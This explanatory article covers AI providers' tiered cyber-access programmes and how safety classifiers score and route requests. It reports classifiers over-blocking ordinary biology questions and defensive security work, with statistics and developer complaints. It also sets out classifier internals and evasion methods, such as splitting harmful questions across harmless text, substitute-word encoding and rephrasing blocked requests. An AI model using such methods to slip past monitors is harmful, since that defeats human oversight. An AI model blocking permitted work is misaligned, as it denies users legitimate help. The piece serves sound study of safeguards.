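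**Defense Access**, the entry tier, covers running a company's security monitoring, responding to incidents, analysing malware, and sorting and validating flaws. Security teams, maintainers of open-source software and independent researchers can apply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) adds that individual researchers may qualify if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities. Anthropic aims to answer applications within two days and sets no default limit on the number of users.

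**Red Team Access** is for organisations whose staff imitate attackers in order to test defences. It adds penetration testing, exploit development and the building of attack tools. Anthropic accepts different evidence from different kinds of applicant:

- A company's own red team shows that the company has a serious security programme, for instance with a current audit certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. It names the team's leader and approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also supplies professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report.
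- An established testing firm needs only one proof in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association.
- A smaller firm without such a proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers. It must also publish information about its services and provide a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months.
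- A government red team provides much the same details about its staff and authority as a company's team, without the proof of a wider security programme.

These reviews are meant to take two weeks, but high demand has made them slower. While waiting, an organisation can use Defense Access if it qualifies. Red Team Access allows at most 75 users, and in Anthropic's developer console every administrator counts towards the total. If an organisation exceeds its limit in the console, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

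**Specialized Access** is for authorised attacks on systems whose failure could endanger lives or disrupt markets, such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Applicants must prove that they are authorised to test such systems and describe what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government, promises no decision date and allows at most 25 users. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, because most operators need help with defence, which Defense Access covers. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier and need no new approval for the models they already use.

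The evidence for the upper tiers mostly shows that an organisation exists, has skilled staff and has a reputation to lose. These checks are sensible because they make it harder for a criminal to invent a testing firm, though they are less effective against one who joins or buys a real firm. The schemes rely on the applicant's own confirmation that a particular test is authorised.

Besides extortion and denial-of-service attacks, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage and election interference at every level. It also prohibits any request with "stated malicious intent", but a classifier can't detect a violation of that rule if the user doesn't reveal a criminal purpose. At Red Team level, classifiers still block some actions in real time, including deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems.

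As at OpenAI, customers often have to take another step after approval. On Enterprise plans, an administrator assigns the tier to a role, and customers of Anthropic's API assign it to a workspace other than the default. The tier then applies to everything those users or that workspace send, and Anthropic's instructions don't mention a switch for individual requests. On the smaller Team plan, access covers every user automatically, so an accountant at a ten-person security firm would get the same loosened safeguards as the firm's malware analyst. OpenAI's design is tighter in this respect, but it gives users an extra setting that they might forget.

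The companies also differ in how they treat firms that serve outside customers. OpenAI limits Daybreak to approved internal use and refers firms with customer-facing products to a separate partner programme. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services run by a firm's own staff, and for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts.

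### How far apart are the tiers?

Anthropic tested its tiers on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated cyberattacks from the security company Irregular. The model has to work through a sequence of steps in an unfamiliar network, where a wrong choice can lead to a dead end. Many older tests cover only one step, such as writing a piece of attack code. The designers study real incidents and lay out the attacker's options as a tree, in which each step depends on earlier ones. They then build a new environment around the tree, with web applications, monitoring tools and simulated employees who may fall for a deception. In some scenarios, the model has to extract login details from recordings of meetings. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot learn the answers in training.

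In each setting, Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 ten of these challenges and five attempts at each, for a total of 50 trials. Help Net Security reported the results for the first three settings in the table, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gave the success rate without safeguards.

| Setting | Blocked trials | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the programme | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
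| Defense Access | 46 of 50, at some point | 4 (8%) |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 (68%) |
| No safeguards | Not applicable | 67.6% |

The tiers have different effects. On the same challenges, the same model went from no successes to four with Defense Access and 34 with Red Team Access, and the gap between those two tiers is too large to be due to chance. Defense Access still stops nearly all complete attacks, as it should, since its holders have permission to investigate attacks but not to carry them out. Red Team Access users lose no measurable capability on this test, because Opus 5.5 did as well as it did with no safeguards.

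With so few trials, the exact rates are somewhat uncertain. If the public safeguards missed 6% of such attacks, a run of 50 blocks would still occur about one time in 20 (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). This calculation treats the trials as independent, although five attempts at the same challenge have a lot in common. The four successes under Defense Access could all come from one challenge that looks like routine defensive work, which would call for fixing one gap, or from four different challenges, which would suggest that patient attackers can sometimes succeed on any challenge.

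A trial would also count as "blocked at some point" if the model mapped a network and found a password before the classifier stopped it. That partial help could be valuable to an attacker with some skill.

The test doesn't separate the top two tiers. ETV Bharat uses the figure without safeguards to represent Specialized Access, but Red Team Access already matches it. The extra permission in Specialized Access covers power grids and similar systems, so a test would need challenges involving such systems to distinguish the two tiers. Irregular also concedes that a simulation can't fully reproduce a real organisation's defences and human behaviour.

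Anthropic changed the account setting and kept the challenges the same, so these figures measure how well the classifiers enforce a tier after the company has assigned it, not what users intend. A criminal who obtained Red Team Access with false documents, or stole an approved account, would have the same 68% success rate as an honest tester. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic says the results give it confidence that it can safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders. The results do support confidence that Defense Access limits the damage from a mistaken approval, but they also show how much capability someone mistakenly approved for Red Team Access would get.

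OpenAI's completion rates have the same limitation. They also measure an easier task, since a model can complete a request for exploit code without getting through a whole attack. The 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber and the 68% for Opus 5.5 therefore cannot be used to judge which company's model is more dangerous. In both companies' tests, though, the large step comes between the entry tier and the tier for authorised attackers.

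### The biology programmes

Biology and cybersecurity have separate programmes, and approval in one field doesn't carry over to the other. Anthropic adjusts only its cybersecurity safeguards for members of the Cyber Verification Program. A verified penetration tester who asks Mythos 5.2 how to alter a virus is still subject to the biology safeguards, while a verified biologist using the same model has different permissions.

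Biologists apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. In September the program was invitation-only, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). By November researchers could apply. Its published rules are much less detailed than those for cybersecurity and have no comparable tiers.

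Unapproved researchers can't avoid the restrictions by choosing Opus 5.5, because Anthropic gave that model the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5.1. The company judges that Opus 5.5 has capabilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons but not to making new ones. The model's safeguards still cover a wide range of ordinary research.

OpenAI's counterpart is GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research that it offers to approved users. OpenAI's cybersecurity scheme also gives the most trusted users a model made for their field. In both fields, Anthropic instead changes the safeguards around a general model.

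### The cybersecurity tiers side by side

The table shows OpenAI's and Anthropic's cybersecurity tiers as each company described them at the start of December. On 15 December, Anthropic will tighten the login requirements for Defense Access.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | What the company checks | User limit | Review target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Standard | Secure coding, threat modelling, patching | No application needed | No security review | None for this tier | None needed |
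| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Flaw triage, malware analysis, incident response, patch validation | Individuals, enterprises, governments | Identity or organisation, intended work | Set by the customer's administrators | None published |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security tests, controlled vulnerability research | Business and enterprise organisations | Separate review from Blue | Set by the customer's administrators | None published |
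| OpenAI Daybreak Red with GPT-6 Cyber | Same as Red, with a newer specialised model | Organisations with Red | Separate model approval and security setup | Set by the customer's administrators | None published |
| Anthropic public models | Code review, patching known flaws, sorting alerts | No application needed | No security review | None for this tier | None needed |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, flaw triage and validation | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business, description of work | No default limit | Two days |
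| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Evidence of a genuine testing team or firm | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems | Organisations | Authority to test such systems, reviewed with the US government | 25 | None set |

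## How is a request classified and routed?

Whatever tier an account holds, software has to decide within moments whether each request is allowed. The engineer who asks a model to show that a flaw can be exploited never meets a reviewer at that point. Her request goes through a series of automatic checks:

1. A very cheap check scores every exchange while the model works.
2. If that score is high enough, a larger and slower classifier examines the same exchange.
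3. The system compares a combined score with a threshold, which can depend on the account's tier.
4. Below the threshold, she gets the model's answer. Above it, she gets a refusal or an answer from a less capable model. If her account keeps triggering flags, the provider may act against the account itself.

The most detailed public account of the first three steps is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a two-stage system meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written set of rules about which content to allow or block, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on artificial examples based on it. By September, Anthropic was using the same design for cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.1.

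### Why the prompt and the answer belong together

The previous version of Anthropic's system used one classifier to examine the prompt and another to examine the answer without the prompt. Attackers could scatter a harmful question through harmless material so the prompt looked innocent. They could also have the model answer in substitute words that made sense only to someone who had seen the prompt.

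Ordinary text has the same problem. Someone who sees only the answer "Set the length to 4,096 and send it twice", without the question, can't tell whether it is advice about a printer or the main step in a break-in.

An exchange classifier scores the prompt first, then scores the answer in batches as the main model writes it, with the prompt as context. A question split into scattered pieces often becomes detectable at this stage because the main model has to reassemble the pieces to answer it. Substitute words in the answer are also easier to catch when the classifier has the prompt that defines them. Cunningham and colleagues needed no special training method. They ran their existing prompt classifier, based on the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, on whole exchanges. This used about 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers, which used a smaller model for answers.

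Disguising a request also makes the model's answers less accurate, because the model has to work through the disguise. Cunningham and colleagues applied two such methods to a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other. The difference worried them because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

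### A score for every token

Running a separate language model on every exchange is expensive, so the final system begins with something much simpler. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it calculates thousands of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

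z = W · ψ + b

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here ψ is the list of activations at one token, W is the list of weights and b is a fixed offset, with W and b learned during training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If there were only two activations, 2 and 1, with weights of 1.5 and −0.5 and an offset of −1, then z would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p would be about 0.82. Anthropic's probe uses activations from every layer of the main model.

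The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations that the main model already calculates. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Scores for single tokens are erratic. One alarming word can produce a high score in a harmless answer, so during training the probe averages z over the latest M tokens:

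average z at token t = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

Anthropic uses M = 16. The invented example below uses M = 4 and sends an exchange to the second classifier when the averaged score gives a probability above 0.7.

| Token | z for this token | Average of last four | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | – | – |
| 2 | −2 | – | – |
| 3 | 4 | – | – |
| 4 | −3 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 5 | −2 | −0.75 | 0.32 |
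| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 0.88 |

Without averaging, the third token alone would give a probability of 0.98 and trigger the check. With averaging, the score crosses the threshold only at the ninth token, after four suspicious tokens in a row. In live use, the system replaces the fixed window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

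Training a probe to score unfinished answers is also difficult because each training label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange can start harmlessly. Suppose two exchanges open with the same polite paragraph and only one goes on to discuss weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token in proportion to e raised to the power of the averaged z. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless then count for very little, so it can score the opening low with little penalty. A confident false alarm counts heavily, which makes sense because a single alarm can cut off the rest of an answer.

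### From a score to a decision

The second classifier, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, examines only what the probe escalates. Escalation doesn't block anything, so the probe's threshold can be low even if it escalates many harmless exchanges. Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment, scoring a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

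The final score keeps some of the probe's opinion:

final z = 0.55 × probe z + 0.45 × classifier z

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. On past attack attempts, their scores agreed less closely than those of two language-model classifiers did.

In the example above, the probe's averaged z was 2. If the second classifier's score is −3, fairly strong evidence that the exchange is harmless, the final z is −0.25 and the probability is 0.44. If its score is 0, which favors neither harmful nor harmless, the final z is 1.1 and the probability is 0.75. If the provider blocks anonymous users above 0.7 and verified defenders above 0.9, both would get an answer in the first case, but only the verified defender would in the second.

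Those thresholds are invented, and a tier can also change which kinds of request count as harmful instead of moving a threshold. Anthropic says that its cybersecurity classifiers cover prohibited uses and, "at general access", high-risk dual use as well, which suggests that they stop covering high-risk dual use once a user is approved. Fable 5.1 also lets everyone look for flaws in source code but blocks the same work on compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to have only the compiled version. A single score for how much a request has to do with hacking couldn't separate those two cases.

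To reduce both misses and false positives, a provider has to improve the classifier itself. When Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to answer more health and biology questions, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

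According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's biology safeguards for GPT-5 also had two stages, but the first was a fast classifier that only checked whether the subject was biology. A topic filter like this is easier to specify, but it sends every biology student's question to the second stage. Anthropic's weapons probe looks for harmful exchanges instead. Its cybersecurity probe is closer to OpenAI's approach, since it escalates traffic it flags as related to cybersecurity.

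### Robustness and cost

Anthropic invited outside red-teamers to break each version of the system, offering maximum bounties of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. They had to find a single method that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious weakness if it drew answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

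| Design | Serious weaknesses | Red-team queries | Computation (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 |
| Two language-model classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier's rate of weaknesses was less than half the old design's, but the counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four serious weaknesses on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. The evidence is stronger when the three designs that score whole exchanges are combined. They had eight weaknesses in about 993,000 queries, compared with 19 expected at the old rate. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the designs protected different Claude models and Anthropic changed the prizes and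 half the questions partway through.

Red-teamers found four methods that worked on all eight questions against the old design, after a self-reported average of 27 hours each. They found one such method against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. However, one red-teamer found a serious weakness in the final system after 30 hours.

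A bounty programme doesn't attract every capable attacker. Experts working outside it, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal attacks against the third design. Cunningham and colleagues also found that ordinary software faults around a classifier could let attacks through, however good the classifier was. All the questions concerned weapons of mass destruction, so the results don't show how well the same design protects against cyberattacks. Security requests are probably harder to sort, since defenders need much of the same help as attackers.

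The savings in computation are easier to verify. In the third design, a small language model screened every exchange, using about a third of the second classifier's computation, and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If the second classifier uses 1 unit per exchange, the average is 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 units, and the first check accounts for 77% of it. Replacing the small model with a probe, which uses almost no extra computation and passes on 5.5% of the traffic, reduces the average to about 0.055 units. This matches the eightfold saving that Anthropic reports for this step. The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier alone, but that figure includes gains from newer classifier models and more efficient software.

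### Do probes improve with larger models?

Wybitul objected that separate classifiers tend to be less capable than the model they monitor. Probes may have less of this problem because they use the main model's own activations. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tested how much the main model's size matters by training probes on 20 models from five open-weight families, using up to a million labelled examples for each of six tasks. The tasks included recognising false statements, harmful requests and harmful requests hidden inside jailbreaks.

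They measured error as the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful example a lower score than a randomly chosen harmless one. (For the first task, false statements take the place of harmful examples.) Guessing would give 0.5. With plenty of labels, the error followed a power law:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions. For false statements and the Qwen2.5 family, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so each doubling in model size cut the error by about 14%. The measured error fell from 0.18 in the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 in the largest (72 billion). The reduction per doubling ranged from 7% to 24% across families.

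Probes on larger models also needed far fewer labels. The probe needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best performance on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but only 240 on the largest. This matters because each new model needs its own probe, and collecting labelled examples of harmful requests is slow.

These results suggest that low-compute first checks will improve as the models they protect grow. However, Wu and Wei's measure averages over all possible thresholds, so a probe can improve on it and still do badly at the one threshold that matters to a provider, where almost nobody is wrongly flagged. A safety team can also use the law to predict a probe's quality before building the probe. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to a family's smaller models, it predicted the error for the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

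### What happens after a flag

A provider that flags the engineer's request still has to decide how to respond. The table compares refusing outright with two ways of passing the request to an older model.

| | Refusal | Fallback on Fable | Codex rerouting in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user gets | No answer, or one that stops partway | An answer from Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology | An answer from GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.3-Codex |
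| How the user can tell | A refusal message, which may name the category | A notice and the name of the model that answered | The model's name in request logs and a notice in the command-line tool |
| How to get the stronger model back | Change the request | Switch back by hand, or start a new conversation | Join OpenAI's trusted access programme |

A refusal gives an attacker the least help, but it also inconveniences an honest user the most. A fallback inconveniences honest users less, which makes it easier for a provider to tolerate a cautious threshold. Anthropic describes a fallback as a far better experience than a refusal from Fable.

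An attacker still gets the older model's help. Anthropic found that its classifiers fired so consistently on cybersecurity tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. This is acceptable only if the provider is comfortable with the older model's capabilities and safeguards. Some requests have no suitable older model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* recommends no fallback when a user tries to make a model reproduce its internal reasoning, and the refusal stands.

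The engineer may notice the fallback long after the flagged request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the app stays on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it, so Opus would also answer if she next asked for help renaming a variable. She can switch back to Fable, but her original request is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again. Editing that message often helps. The classifier also checks files, search results and anything else the model takes in, so a log file containing an attacker's commands could cause a flag even if her question was innocent.

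Developers who use Anthropic's API get a refusal unless they turn on fallback to another model. They can let Anthropic choose the replacement or list up to three models to try in order. After a fallback, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the replacement for about an hour, which avoids paying for attempts that would probably fail. If the classifier interrupts an answer that is already appearing on screen, the replacement continues from the text so far. If the replacement is too busy, the user gets the refusal.

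Anthropic also uses billing to discourage people from testing the classifiers repeatedly. It charges for some requests that it refuses before producing any output, including those flagged for biology or for extracting the model's reasoning, but not those flagged for cybersecurity. The company says it charges only in the categories where it measures few false positives.

Both companies' rerouting is meant to be visible, although OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* shows that the notices for Codex initially appeared only in a test version of its command-line tool. Fable 5's safeguard on requests for help with developing frontier language models was invisible at launch. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic made it visible after criticism and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff". An attacker can learn from a notice which attempts failed, but without one, an honest user can't tell a safeguard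 from a weak model and has no reason to report a false positive.

### Checks on a request and checks on an account

So far, the engineer's request has been judged mostly on its own content and the conversation it belongs to. This is a request-level check, and its effects end with the request or the conversation. An account-level check is based on what an account has done over time and can change what the account may do next.

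OpenAI introduced account-level checks with GPT-5. The company sorts requests by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests receives errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. For an individual user, OpenAI may first take the milder step of withholding an answer until further checks are complete.

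One account often serves many people. The retailer's shopping assistant sends thousands of shoppers' questions through one company account, so a few shoppers asking about dangerous chemicals could put the whole company's access at risk. OpenAI therefore suggests that developers attach a safety identifier, a scrambled code for each end user, to every request. OpenAI can then block one shopper without affecting the others. It can't currently unblock an identifier, so a mistaken block is permanent for that code. A blocked shopper could also get a new code by opening another account with the retailer, unless the retailer prevents it.

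Codex's early cybersecurity checks also worked at account level. A developer whose work looked suspicious could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex and had to join Trusted Access for Cyber to get it back. OpenAI acknowledged that the programme "may not be a good fit for everyone" and said it planned to move to request-level checks in most cases. This makes sense for mistaken flags, because a web developer who triggers the classifier once would lose the stronger model only for that request and would not have to prove who they are to get it back.

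Request-level checks are weaker against an attacker who, like Wybitul's, splits a harmful project into ordinary-looking requests. Finding that pattern requires records, which is one reason Anthropic retains data for 30 days. Some business customers object to a supplier keeping their data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a planned alternative, in which automated monitoring runs on prompts and answers stored in the customer's own systems. Until it is available, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no data retention, and Anthropic must rely largely on catching misuse as it happens.

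## How often are requests misclassified, and why?

Anthropic's published flag rates for its classifiers range from 0.03% of traffic to nearly 5% of sessions. The rates cover different subjects, use different units and combine correct flags with mistaken ones, so they don't show which classifiers are more accurate.

### What the published rates count

| Safeguard | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
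| Weapons classifiers, 2025 | 0.38% | Refusals as a share of production traffic |
| Weapons classifiers, January 2026 | 0.05% | Flags as a share of production traffic, in a trial that blocked nothing |
| Fable 5's safeguard on AI development, June 2026 | About 0.03% | Anthropic's estimate of the share of traffic affected |
| Fable 5's classifiers, June 2026 | Under 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback |
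| Fable 5's biology classifier, August 2026 | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks, compared with the launch version |
| Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier, September 2026 | About 60% fewer | Interventions per Claude Code session, compared with Fable 5 |
| Fable 5.2's classifiers, November 2026 | About 55% fewer | Blocks in early testing on three products, compared with Fable 5.1 |

The first two figures are the easiest to compare because Cunningham and colleagues report both, and both systems cover the same kinds of weapon. The rate fell more than sevenfold, although some of that drop could reflect a change in what users asked.

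A low refusal rate is also partly a choice, because developers can fix it in advance by setting the classifier's threshold. For two of their earlier designs, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and then measured how hard each system was to fool. With this method, a better classifier catches more attacks at the same refusal rate.

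The 5% figure uses a different unit. A session can contain many requests, and one flag is enough to count the whole session. If a classifier flags each request with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flag in a session of n requests is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 0.05%, this gives 0.5% for a session of 10 requests and 4.9% for a session of 100. The same classifier could therefore produce both the January figure and something close to the June one. In practice, flags cluster because someone who asks one question about viruses often asks another. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how long sessions are and how flags are spread among them.

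Fable 5's classifiers almost certainly flag a larger share of requests than the weapons classifiers, since they cover far more subjects. They cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers.

A refusal rate also differs from a false-positive rate, because some refusals are correct. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, then:

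flag rate = h × recall + (1 − h) × false-positive rate

The weapons classifiers' flag rate of 0.05% is roughly an upper limit on their false-positive rate for that month of traffic. If one request in 10,000 were harmful and recall were 95%, the false-positive rate would be about 0.04%. If harmful requests were much rarer, it would be almost 0.05%.

The term "false positive" has two meanings. When Anthropic explains its biology safeguards, it defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the classifier's scope. Virology is within the scope, so a flag on a vaccine researcher's virology question doesn't count, although it would under the ordinary definition because the request is legitimate. A company using Anthropic's definition can therefore report very few false positives even if it blocks a whole profession's legitimate requests.

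### Why the number of blocks fell

The August reduction came from a retrained biology classifier. Anthropic first described the reduction as 85% fewer biology fallbacks across its products, but its September launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, describes it as 85% fewer flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Only the first figure includes questions that Anthropic still wants to block, such as those on toxicology or molecular design. Both figures can be right if elementary questions made up nearly all of the early fallbacks, which is plausible because Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

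Anthropic attributes part of the September reduction in cybersecurity interventions to a policy change that allowed everyone to use Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws. Once the company permits a kind of request, blocks on it disappear even if the classifier is no better at telling attackers from defenders. The announcement doesn't separate the effect of the new policy from that of better classification.

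Help Net Security broke the November figure down into about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks. If those two subjects accounted for nearly all blocks on Fable 5.1, cybersecurity must have made up about three quarters of them, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, the classifiers improved, because raising the threshold alone would have let more attacks through.

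The September figure of a 60% cut in cybersecurity blocks is for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the November figure of a further 60% also covers its chat app and its Cowork product. The two therefore can't be combined to conclude that 16% of the original blocks remain. Neither figure measures how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

### Sending the classifier harmless questions

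A more direct way to measure false positives is to send requests that are known to be harmless. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a pseudonymous paper, did this in June with 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for AI models. It took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects and sent each one separately through Claude Code. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, while Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43, or 36%.

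| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Another asked which of the senses detect chemicals.

The overall block rate of 36% is a poor guide to ordinary use, because it depends on which subjects the author chose. The rates for individual subjects are more useful, though 15 questions per subject is a small sample. Blocking all 15 questions is compatible with a true rate as low as about 82%, and blocking none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics is compatible with a rate as high as about 6%.

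The headline finding is that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology. This is weak evidence of a real difference, since a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the true rates were equal. But the results fit a classifier that flags biology without judging how dangerous each question is, and Anthropic later confirmed that this was roughly how it had launched the model.

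Anthropic's own test of harmless requests found far lower rates. In the system card for Fable 5.1, a report on the model's testing, Fable 5 refuses 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects through the API and 0.59% in the Claude app. Anthropic ran that test without the production classifiers, which caused the blocks in the MMLU test. Its results therefore measure only how often the model itself refuses, and the 0.01% would be little help to a biology teacher choosing a model.

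### How blocks distort benchmark scores

Companies that compare AI models ran into the same problem. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that one of these companies, Vals AI, scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's classifiers had blocked, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a wrong answer, Fable 5's score fell to 55.56% and it came 94th.

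The difference of 37.62 percentage points is the share of questions that the classifiers blocked and Opus then answered correctly, so the classifiers blocked at least that share. If Opus answered 90% of the blocked questions correctly, the classifiers blocked about 42% of the test, and Fable answered about 95% of the remaining questions correctly.

Neither published score measures Fable 5's knowledge of science, because the higher one is the joint result of two models and the lower one counts questions that never reached Fable as wrong answers. But a scientist using Anthropic's app would have got something close to the higher score, while a developer using the API without turning on fallback would have got the lower one.

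Counting refusals as failures barely changes a broad average. It lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index of economically useful tasks from 75.14% to 74.92%. A company choosing a model for accounting could safely ignore the problem, but a biology laboratory relying on the same index would badly underestimate it.

Other testers found very different rates. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI agents on long tasks, the rate was about 35%. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. MMLU's computer security questions triggered no blocks, probably because they asked for textbook knowledge, which Anthropic classes as benign.

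Anthropic's own results give another estimate of how much the safeguards lower scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents working from a computer's command line, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Both use the same underlying model, so the safeguards probably explain most of the gap, though some of it could be chance. The scoring rule also differs between tests, since Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero whenever a safeguard intervened on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but let an Opus model finish the task on most of its other tests.

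Testing without safeguards produces a score for a model the public can't use, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. If safeguards are on, the score can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts a classifier. Testers can partly solve these problems by publishing both scores with the block rate and the date.

### Complaints from developers and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic lists secure coding, debugging and fixing known flaws as benign, and says that blocks on such work are likely to be false positives. Developers still encountered these blocks, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the interventions as a major source of criticism from developers. Joseph Perla, a company founder, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

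Anthropic found in tests that its classifiers block some purely defensive cybersecurity work. The company sampled cybersecurity-related traffic to two older Opus models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's.

In reply, Anthropic told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would loosen the safeguards over time. It argued that a single case of misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise classifier would also have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

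The blogger thezvi defends this choice in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argues that users who get a fallback 5% of the time should compare that with having only Opus, because Anthropic would not have released the model without safeguards. This is persuasive for a programmer who gets Fable's help in the other 95% of sessions, but much less so for a biologist, who at launch got almost nothing from Fable that Opus didn't already offer. A block can also be more disruptive than a weaker answer. In the MMLU test, blocked requests returned an error instead of a fallback, and the author warned that one error could stop a larger job involving several agents.

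Some false positives result from telling users about the safeguards. When Anthropic made Fable 5's hidden safeguard on AI development visible, a spokesperson told Fortune that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Attackers who can see that a request was blocked can rephrase it until it gets through, so the provider has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. thezvi quotes a user who said, probably as a joke, that Fable helped with a research project as long as "for safety reasons" appeared every six words. If a phrase like that did work, an attacker could use it too.

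### How many harmful requests do the classifiers catch?

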